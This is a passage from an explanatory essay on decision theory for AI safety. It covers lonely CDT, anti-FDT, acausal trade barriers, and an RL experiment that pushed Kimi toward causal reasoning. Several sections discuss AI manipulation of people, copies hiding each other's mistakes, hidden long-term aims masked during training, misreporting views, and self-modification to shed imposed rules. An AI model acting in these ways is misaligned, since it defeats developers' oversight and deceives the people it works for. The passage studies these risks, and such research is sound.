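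Koen Holtman, a researcher who works on related designs, considered how lonely CDT would perform in standard reinforcement learning. If a person in the AI's surroundings supplies the reward, every policy has the same expected reward under lonely CDT, so the AI has no incentive to do its job. If the reward comes from a sensor, the AI may do well, and Holtman expects it to have less incentive to deceive or control bystanders because it can't take its effects on them into account when planning.

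Whether the agent can plan over several steps depends on its prior about its own future actions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compared two such priors. If the agent assumes it will do nothing after the present moment, it won't begin a plan that needs a second step, and it can't think a problem through, because careful thought takes many steps. If it assumes it will keep choosing much as it does now, it can start building a paperclip factory and trust its later self to finish. It can then plan long-term whenever reaching the goal doesn't require it to change anyone's decision. Shimi confirmed this reading but did not know where the right prior should come from.

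Shimi and Hubinger tried several variants and preferred the original. One variant cuts links only after they have passed through a set number of decisions, and allowing even one decision brings back deception in the repeated imitation task. Another also cuts the links between other agents, so an AI using it could not understand how people influence each other. In two more, the agent assumes that other agents will do whatever is worst for it, so it cannot choose sensibly in several of the test problems.

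They argue that lonely CDT could still be useful in an AI that only simulates. An AI whose goal is to output what HCH would output does not need to influence anyone. If HCH is honest and wise, they expect the AI's answers to be honest and wise too, and the AI would have no motive of its own to deceive.

### Kites, buttons and unlabelled people

Collman's main objection is that almost any action changes what someone can later do. He imagines an agent deciding whether to burn a person's kite. The person might move the kite left, move it right or wave their arms angrily. Because the agent must treat the person's behaviour as fixed, it could be 99% sure that the kite no longer exists and 80% sure that the person is still flying it. Holtman thought the model would still produce an answer, perhaps by predicting that the person would mime holding a kite, but he accepted that strange predictions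 could lead to bad decisions.

Hubinger was willing to accept the inconsistency, since it arises only at the moment of decision and would not matter to an AI that was imitating HCH. Collman suggested removing it by having the agent treat the options open to other people as fixed too. The agent would then believe that its attempt to burn the kite would fail, and that most of its other actions would achieve very little.

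A lonely agent may also harm people without wanting to deceive them. It will take an action for a tiny gain that doesn't depend on anyone's decision, even if the action has terrible effects on what other people do. Hubinger answered that developers would see this in training and correct it. Collman doubted that they could find an agent that reasoned this way and consistently behaved well in training.

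He also found a form of manipulation that the rule permits. Suppose a person is about to press button A or button B, and the AI swaps the wiring so that each button does what the other used to do. The AI has influenced the result of the person's choice, but not the choice itself. Shimi replied that the AI would have no reason to conceal the swap, because it would not expect concealment to affect anybody. Collman agreed that it wouldn't try to hide the swap. But if developers kept correcting the tricks they noticed, only the ones they hadn't noticed would remain.

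The scheme depends on the AI labeling people as agents. An AI that models a person as a mechanism with no agents among its parts will manipulate that mechanism as readily as it would a lock. One commenter imagined such an AI reasoning that it could never influence an agent, but that it had found useful "inputs to deterministic biological neural nets". Shimi and Hubinger hope that an AI trained on human writing will already have the concept of an agent, and that copying people's habit of seeing agents everywhere would make it err on the safe side. Training could also teach the AI to see fewer agents, since that would give it more ways to get things done.

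The plan to use lonely CDT for simulation has a similar problem. A good simulation of HCH would probably contain parts that are agents. The lonely AI would believe that it could not influence those parts, and so would make poor decisions about how to build or adjust them. Hubinger called this "a real concern". Collman later wrote that lonely CDT removes the incentives it is meant to remove, but that he expected it to be too broken to be useful.

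The rule also doesn't help against simulators that reward an AI's copies. The simulator can use a simple program to check what each copy does and reward it accordingly. No agent's decision lies between the copy's action and the reward, so lonely CDT has no causal link to remove.

### Armstrong's anti-FDT rule

Stuart Armstrong's proposal addresses a different weakness, which he illustrated with two Oracles. A causal Oracle gave a harmful answer because an FDT Oracle was committed to giving one. Armstrong wanted a rule that would keep such offers from influencing an AI.

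His anti-FDT rule has two steps. The agent first works out what the world would be like if its decision procedure produced some default output, such as a blank page. It uses FDT's kind of supposition for this, so any copy of the agent also produces the default, and anyone who predicts the agent predicts the default. The agent then holds that world fixed and picks the action with the best causal consequences in it. If a₀ is the default, the rule is roughly:

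Anti-FDT: value of a = Σ P(outcome | do(my decision procedure outputs a₀), do(a)) × U(outcome)

The second intervention changes only the agent's physical act. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the default is to take one box and the predictor never errs. The agent imagines a world where the predictor expected one-boxing, so the opaque box holds $1,000,000. Taking both boxes in that world would bring $1,001,000, so the agent takes both. But the real predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. The agent takes both boxes whatever its default is, and it defects against its copies for the same reason.

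Suppose the first Oracle uses anti-FDT, with a blank page as its default. A blank page does not lead anyone to build a hostile AI, so in the imagined world the second Oracle gains nothing from a harmful answer and answers honestly. The first Oracle's best reply is then to answer honestly too. The second Oracle can predict this, so it has no reason to offer the deal.

The second Oracle might instead pretend that it will give the harmful answer whatever happens. If the first Oracle believes this, the imagined world does contain a harmful answer, so it gives in, as a causal reasoner would. Armstrong's remedy is for the anti-FDT agent to notice that its opponent has no real interest in giving a harmful answer to a blank page. The agent must also watch for an opponent whose creator built it to be stubborn for this purpose, and in that case ask what the creator would have done if it had expected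 the default.

Anti-FDT therefore loses one of CDT's attractions, because the agent has to judge its opponent's motives and see through bluffs. Armstrong considers its task easier in one respect than that of an FDT agent, which must tell trades from extortion so that it can accept trades and refuse extortion. An anti-FDT agent doesn't need to make that distinction because it treats both as if they were not happening.

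The rule also makes the agent mispredict how others will respond to it. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Suppose the agent wins if the coins match and its opponent wins if they differ. If the agent's default is heads, it imagines that the opponent will show tails, so it shows tails itself. An opponent that can follow this reasoning shows heads and wins every time.

Armstrong says that anti-FDT is not a good decision theory for an aligned AI. An anti-FDT agent can foresee its losses, so it would design a successor that followed some other rule, as a causal reasoner would. Designers would have to prevent both the AI and the training process from removing anti-FDT. They would also have to settle in advance the AI's beliefs about where it is, because an anti-FDT agent that thinks it may be one of several copies starts to behave like an FDT agent.

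### Changing the goal instead of the rule

Armstrong's earlier *Acausal trade barriers* keeps the decision theory the same but changes how Clippy, the paperclip-maker, scores outcomes. Suppose some event almost certainly switches Clippy on, but has a tiny chance of never happening. Clippy's new score is the number of paperclips that exist, minus the number it would expect to exist if it had never been switched on.

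If Clippy and Stapley both cooperate, Stapley makes 10 paperclips. Stapley cannot know whether Clippy is running, so it would have made them even if Clippy were not, and Clippy scores 10 − 10 = 0. If both defect, Clippy makes 1 paperclip that would not otherwise have existed, and scores 1 − 0 = 1. If Stapley's goal is changed in the same way, both prefer to defect, although each knows that the other will make the same choice.

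This approach has the advantage of not requiring CDT, which a self-modifying AI would abandon. Armstrong noted that designers could combine the approach with a decision theory that an AI would want to keep. An AI also generally has reason to preserve its goals when it rewrites itself, so the barrier might last longer than a decision rule the AI regarded as a handicap.

But the barrier works only if the partner cannot tell whether Clippy exists. If Stapley would make paperclips only after confirming that Clippy was running, Clippy would score the full 10 by cooperating, and the trade would go ahead. Armstrong said he was still quite confused by acausal trade when he wrote the proposal, and he later considered anti-FDT a more principled way to prevent it.

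### Limiting the agent

Yudkowsky suggests keeping CDT and restricting the AI that uses it. In his exchange with Cohen, he gave the first advanced AI the single modest job of preventing the next, unaligned one, perhaps built three months later, from destroying the world. He thought a causal reasoner could plausibly do this if it thought only about a narrow range of things, was not a general superintelligence and could not freely modify itself. The narrow range covers things near in probability as well as in space and time, and the limit on self-modification is there to preserve the other two restrictions.

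These conditions address gaps in CDT. An AI that thinks only about nearby things does not consider what a distant civilisation might be simulating. One that ignores improbable possibilities does not consider a hostile agent with a 1% chance of existing, however many copies the agent might run. The AI would have to discard this possibility before counting the copies, since otherwise the copies could make it seem likely. An AI that cannot rewrite itself does not become Son-of-CDT, the successor that cooperates with its own later copies.

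The conditions offer less protection against opponents close at hand. Stopping other people from building dangerous AI would probably involve dealing with companies and governments, some of which could make threats or commit themselves first. That job may also need broader thinking than the conditions allow. Yudkowsky did not consider a causal reasoner suitable for anything more ambitious, such as working out and carrying out what humanity would want if it knew more, and he thought nobody should attempt that with a first advanced AI anyway.

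He still wanted designers to understand logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT, before they built a causal reasoner, so that they would know which kinds of thinking to restrict. He also cited a programmer's rule of thumb that people who write the most sophisticated program they can are not clever enough to debug it, so they should understand a program one step more advanced than the one they write. For example, he would trust someone who understood quicksort but chose mergesort to sort a list because it was easier to debug. He would not trust someone who chose mergesort because it was the best method they could grasp.

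Rob Bensinger, who has worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has explained that the institute was interested in decision theory mainly because CDT and EDT both recommend strange and inconsistent behaviour in some cases, which suggests that people do not yet understand how decision-making works. He thought that clearing up this confusion would help researchers understand optimisation in general. The institute's interest did not come from a fear that someone would think CDT correct and build it into an AI, or that AI systems would not be "decision-theoretic" enough. Bensinger was content for an AI to acquire correct reasoning without anyone programming it in, so long as the AI was safe and its developers could still see the properties that made it safe.

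## Whether training can install and preserve causal reasoning

Developers train a modern language model to predict text and then reward some of its answers over others. Its way of making decisions emerges from both stages, not from a rule that someone wrote into it. A designer who wanted a causal reasoner would have to find training that produced one, and later training or the model's own reasoning could undo the result.

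### Where the models start

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal survey from early 2026, put Newcomb's problem to seven leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, by contrast, the most common answer was to take both boxes, at about 39%.

The models also faced the smoking problem, which has the same structure as the kitten case. One model declined to answer and the other six chose to smoke. FDT recommends this combination of smoking and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but an evidential reasoner would also give these answers if it accepted the tickle defence for smoking and not for Newcomb's problem.

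A follow-up question makes it harder to credit the models with any one theory. It replaced the million dollars with $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected values under EDT are now:

One box: 0.99 × 1,001 = $990.99

Both boxes: 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001 = $1,010.01

FDT gives the same figures, so both theories now recommend taking two boxes. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok did this calculation but still took one box. So did Claude, which reasoned as if the predictor never erred, in which case taking one box still pays a dollar more.

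The survey used only a few prompts per model and asked for "personal" answers, and the models' stated confidence varied between attempts. A model may also give the answer the user seems likely to prefer. One commenter on the Kimi experiment described below pointed out that people who bring up FDT are usually fans of it.

Earlier models also leaned towards one-boxing. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found that models were more likely to one-box if they scored higher on questions about decision theory or on general tests of ability. Those models are long out of date, but the unanimous preference of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for FDT fits the pattern. The cause is unclear. Stronger models may reason better, they may have absorbed more of what LessWrong users have written on the subject, or human raters may have preferred answers that sounded cooperative.

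### Training Kimi against its copies

Oesterheld and colleagues also asked whether reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, could push a model towards CDT if the training included Newcomb-like problems. They particularly wondered whether the effect would extend to abstract questions. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports a test on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

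The experimenters wrote 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which the other player was another instance of the model with the same weights and prompt. In one version, the owners of two stalls at a one-day fair must each decide whether to keep the standard price or slash it. Slashing is defection, and the payoffs are those of the earlier twin example. (Some versions gave a lone defector 10.) The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "defect" and "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the game. In a sample answer from the first step of training, it went back and forth at length and then kept its price, reasoning that an identical instance would reach the same conclusion.

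At each step, Kimi produced 16 answers to each prompt. Each answer's grade was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. Training then made answers with above-average grades more likely and those with below-average grades less likely.

Let c be the share of the group that cooperates. In a large group, the grades with the standard payoffs are:

Cooperator: c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1

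Defector: c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0 = 2c

Group average: c × (2c − 1) + (1 − c) × 2c = c

A cooperator therefore falls short of the average by 1 − c, and a defector exceeds it by c. Defectors are never below average, so the training never penalises them. If all 16 answers agree, every grade equals the average and that group has no effect. (In a group of 16, the gap between a defector and a cooperator is 17/15 instead of 1, because no answer plays against itself.)

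The training converged after 70 steps. Since the group's average grade is c, Kimi's average score fell as cooperation disappeared, and one commenter compared the result to brain damage. The experimenters replied that this is how standard reinforcement learning behaves when copies play each other. Each update improves the model's score while holding the copies' behaviour fixed, which is also how CDT evaluates an action. The trained Kimi would outscore the original against any given opponent, and it does worse only because its opponents have changed along with it.

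### How Kimi's opinions changed

The experimenters then asked Kimi which decision theory is correct. Over 1,000 samples, it chose CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. They also gave it the 130 questions about a model's attitudes from DTBench, a test set developed by Oesterheld and colleagues. Twenty-four answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The net change is about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT before training, so most of Kimi's evidential answers remained.

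The change extended well beyond the game used in training. Only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were abstract, and 3 were about stag hunts, games in which cooperating is best only if the other player cooperates too.

But the new opinion depended heavily on the wording of the question. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. When the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it answered no in all 20 samples, both before and after training. Mentioning LessWrong seems to have been enough to make the trained model reason its way back to the conclusion that cooperation is rational.

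The experimenters wanted to show that the effect is possible, so they chose a simple environment where it would be easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies will train their models on games so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary multi-agent training might have a weaker and noisier effect, though there could be far more of this training. They have no good estimate of the overall effect, and further training might easily reverse it. They propose that one team try to induce sympathy for CDT through more realistic training while another tries to prevent it.

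### Whether Kimi learned causal reasoning

Kimi's defection is not by itself evidence of CDT. One commenter, who generally prefers FDT, thought FDT probably recommends defecting in this set-up too. The grading suggests why an FDT agent might at least see no reason to cooperate. Training responds only to how far each answer's score is from the group's average, and these differences always add up to zero. If all the copies cooperate, none scores higher than the others, and the same is true if they all defect. An FDT agent that wanted training to reinforce its answer would therefore gain nothing from joint cooperation.

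An evidential reasoner can have a reason to defect against its twin even if it cares only about the points. Language models answer partly at random, so two instances with the same weights have the same probability of cooperating but may still act differently. If a model knows that probability exactly, its own action gives it no further evidence about what its twin will do, and EDT recommends defecting. If it knows only that the probability is either 0 or 1, it can infer its twin's action from its own, and EDT recommends cooperating.

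Now suppose the model considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its twin then cooperates with probability ⅔ given that the model cooperates, and ⅓ given that it defects:

Cooperate: 2 × ⅔ − 1 = ⅓

Defect: 2 × ⅓ = ⅔

EDT recommends defecting here as well, consistent with the earlier result that, with these payoffs, an evidential reasoner cooperates only if the chance of a match is above 75%.

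The training rewarded defection regardless of the reasoning behind it, so it could have strengthened a causal argument, an evidential argument about random sampling, or indifference to the other instance's points. The commenter still found Kimi's shift towards CDT unsurprising, because CDT offers the most straightforward argument for defecting and people associate it with defection. Kimi's answers to the seven predictor questions also suggest that it learned more than indifference to its copies, since selfishness alone is no reason to take both boxes.

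### Learning in Newcomb-like environments

The direction of the effect had a basis in theory. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as their actions. Its example is a self-driving car. If the car alternates at random between careful and aggressive driving, careful driving may look clearly better. But once a company deploys thousands of careful cars, other drivers learn that they can safely cut in front of them, and the advantage shrinks.

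Bell and colleagues considered "value-based" learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's probability p of taking one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. The opaque box can hold 10 units of reward, and the other box always holds 5:

One box: 10p

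Both boxes: 10p + 5

Average reward of the policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to take one box every time, for a reward of 10. But at any given probability p of one-boxing, a learner that tries both actions gets 5 more from two-boxing. It therefore two-boxes more and more often, until it always takes both boxes and gets 5.

A policy is "ratifiable" if every action it takes is the best available to an agent that follows that policy. Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner that estimates the value of its actions settles on a policy at all, that policy must be ratifiable, provided that its estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing the actions it rates highest. When the learner plays a symmetric game against a copy of itself, the ratifiable policies are those where neither player could gain by changing its action alone. In the twin prisoner's dilemma,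 only defection meets this condition.

A learner may also fail to settle on a policy. In one game that Bell and colleagues constructed, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each of three actions with equal probability, but a common type of learner tends to move away from that policy whenever it gets close. So even in theory, reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a stable causal reasoner.

The proof that rules out one-boxing requires the learner to keep trying both actions. If it stops experimenting, it may keep taking one box indefinitely, because it never finds out that taking both would bring more. This could matter for strong models, because a model that cooperates with its copies every time produces no defecting answers for training to reward, just as a unanimous group had no effect on Kimi. The experimenters chose prompts on which Kimi's initial rate of cooperation varied. A designer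 starting with a more consistent cooperator might first have to get it to defect occasionally, perhaps by training it on written examples.

Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods, the kind used on Kimi, to future work. These methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without a table of estimated values. A commenter on the Kimi experiment extended the reasoning to policy-gradient methods. All the answers in a group come from the same weights, so they have the same p and face the same prediction. They differ only in whether they take the second box, and those that do score higher.

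### Training that pushes the other way

The push towards defection depends on rewarding individual actions. Suppose developers instead make many slightly different versions of a model, have each play against copies of itself, and keep those with the highest scores. With the standard payoffs, a version that cooperates with probability p earns on average:

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × (−1) + (1 − p)p × 2 = p

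Commenters on the Kimi experiment raised the possibility that the most cooperative version of a model would win under "evolution strategies", an existing way of training neural networks by varying their weights. One suggested that competition between companies might have a similar effect. If models that cooperate with their own copies do better work, customers will choose them, and their successors will make up more of the market.

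Developers can also reward each agent with the team's total score. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the total is 2 points if both players cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Cooperating then adds 1 to a player's reward whatever the other does, so even a causal reasoner cooperates. The experimenters think companies probably do something like this when they train groups of agents to work together.

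A model trained on team rewards could in principle learn to cooperate and remain a causal reasoner, but one commenter doubted that it would. Most of the theories in its training data that support cooperating with a twin are rivals of CDT, so rewarding cooperation would probably shift the model towards them. If so, companies that train their agents to work well together will tend to weaken the causal reasoning that a safety researcher might want. Another participant expected commercial pressure to produce something closer to Son-of-CDT, which cooperates with its later copies but not with distant civilisations.

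### How an overseer's scoring shapes the agent

In some training, a person or another AI judges each answer, so the judge's decision theory may matter. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, analyses an agent whose only goal is a high score from its overseer. The overseer bases the score on its estimate of how much good the action has done. Each can use either CDT or EDT, the agent to maximise the score and the overseer to calculate it.

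An agent and its overseer may favor different decision theories, and which theory determines the agent's choice depends on what the overseer sees. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and the overseer scores the agent afterwards by counting its winnings. A causal agent then takes both boxes and an evidential agent takes one, whatever the overseer believes about decision theory.

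If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, it has to estimate the winnings. With q as a causal overseer's probability that the million is there, the scores are:

| Overseer's rule | Score for one box | Score for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| CDT | 1,000,000q | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |

Either kind of agent takes one box under the first overseer and both boxes under the second. The agent's score now depends only on its action, so the overseer's decision theory determines its choice, rather than its own.

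Once the agent has taken one box, a causal overseer should believe that the agent probably won the million, since causal and evidential reasoners learn from past actions in the same way. But scoring the agent on this belief would train it to take one box. To get causal behaviour, the overseer must give scores that it knows are inaccurate estimates of what the agent achieved.

Oesterheld notes that an overseer can judge cooperation with agents in distant parts of the universe only by the action, because nobody will observe the results. A causal overseer could therefore discourage acausal trade even in an agent that used EDT to maximise its score. The overseer has less control over copies that check each other's work, since it may later learn whether a plan succeeded. If it scores the checkers by the outcome, their own decision theory matters. Oesterheld concludes that when the overseer uses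 information about both actions and outcomes, designers need to get both the overseer's and the agent's decision theories right.

His analysis covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and leaves aside how the agent learns. It also assumes that the agent's goal is to get the score. A more immediate difficulty is that developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models. A grader that shared the current preference for FDT might predict better results from an agent that took one box, and would reward it for doing so.

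### Behaviour after long reflection

A model's opinions about decision theory may differ from how it acts in games like those used in training. It may act differently still when the stakes are high and it has had a long time to think. The Kimi experiment measured the model's opinions and its behavior in such games. Safety depends mostly on what a model does after long deliberation when the stakes are high, and no experiment has yet tested whether a trained preference for CDT persists under those conditions.

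In theory, reinforcement learning should make models act more like causal reasoners, yet stronger models express less sympathy for CDT. A commenter on the Kimi experiment concluded that either companies' training doesn't reward causal behaviour in practice, or models are learning to misreport their views. A contributor to DTBench favoured a simpler explanation, that companies are not yet doing much of the relevant multi-agent training. Kundu and colleagues found that most models cooperate with an identical player, which suggests that models' behaviour still broadly matches their stated views.

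The commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* who thought current training teaches reward-seekers to defect saw no way to guarantee that they would not later change themselves to cooperate. The commenter expected long-term values to "win out upon serial reasoning", meaning a long chain of thought in which each step builds on the last. An AI that cares about the distant future can work out what it will lose by following CDT, and it has the reasons described earlier to rewrite itself. It may not need access to its own weights. If it reasons before every action, it can adopt a new policy by concluding that the policy is better, and it can leave that conclusion in its notes for later instances.

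Kimi's answers offer some support for this worry, since the word "LessWrong" in a question was enough to lead the model to reason its way out of its new view. But Kimi also reasoned at length on the other questions and still endorsed CDT more often than before, which is some evidence against the worry. Training can evidently change the conclusion a chain of thought reaches, at least when the chain is a few pages long and nothing is at stake.

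An AI with hidden long-term aims could defect against its copies throughout training, for the same reason that the robot on the grid went to corner A. Its developers would see the behaviour they wanted but learn nothing about how it would treat its copies afterwards.

### What developers might choose

Researchers disagree about whether companies should want causal reasoners. One commenter on the Kimi experiment called the push towards CDT one of the few effects of reinforcement learning that make AI safer by default. The experimenters think misaligned AI systems using CDT might find some takeover strategies harder to carry out, but they warn that such systems could also overlook ways of avoiding the worst outcomes, and that turf wars between causal agents might disrupt a company's internal security.

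*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* argues that the models' apparent preference for FDT is good, because an agent that cares about what kind of agent it is will cooperate better and act with more integrity. This assumes that cooperation among AI systems benefits people, but two copies of a model could also cooperate by hiding each other's mistakes. The survey also describes a project at Redwood Research, led by three of Oesterheld's co-authors or colleagues from the 2024 study, that is motivated by the concern that companies might train their models towards CDT without noticing.

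The question is part of the wider 2026 debate about AI character, which includes *AI character is a big deal*. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith generally favour good values and judgement over strict rules and decision procedures. (Carlsmith's objections to CDT came up earlier.) They think fixed rules make most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. The last condition fits a causal reasoner that pays a blackmailer because it has no commitment to refuse.

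Askell and Carlsmith also report that training Claude in even narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Similarly, a model trained to defect against its copies might learn that it is the kind of agent that takes advantage of others whenever it can, instead of learning to weigh only the effects of its actions.

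The document gives the highest priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, and asks Claude to hold to this even when it is confident in its own reasoning to the contrary. An instance that followed this instruction would not help another instance evade oversight, whether it reasoned causally or evidentially. A developer who mainly wants instances to expose each other's faults could train for that directly, by planting faults in one instance's work and rewarding another for reporting them.
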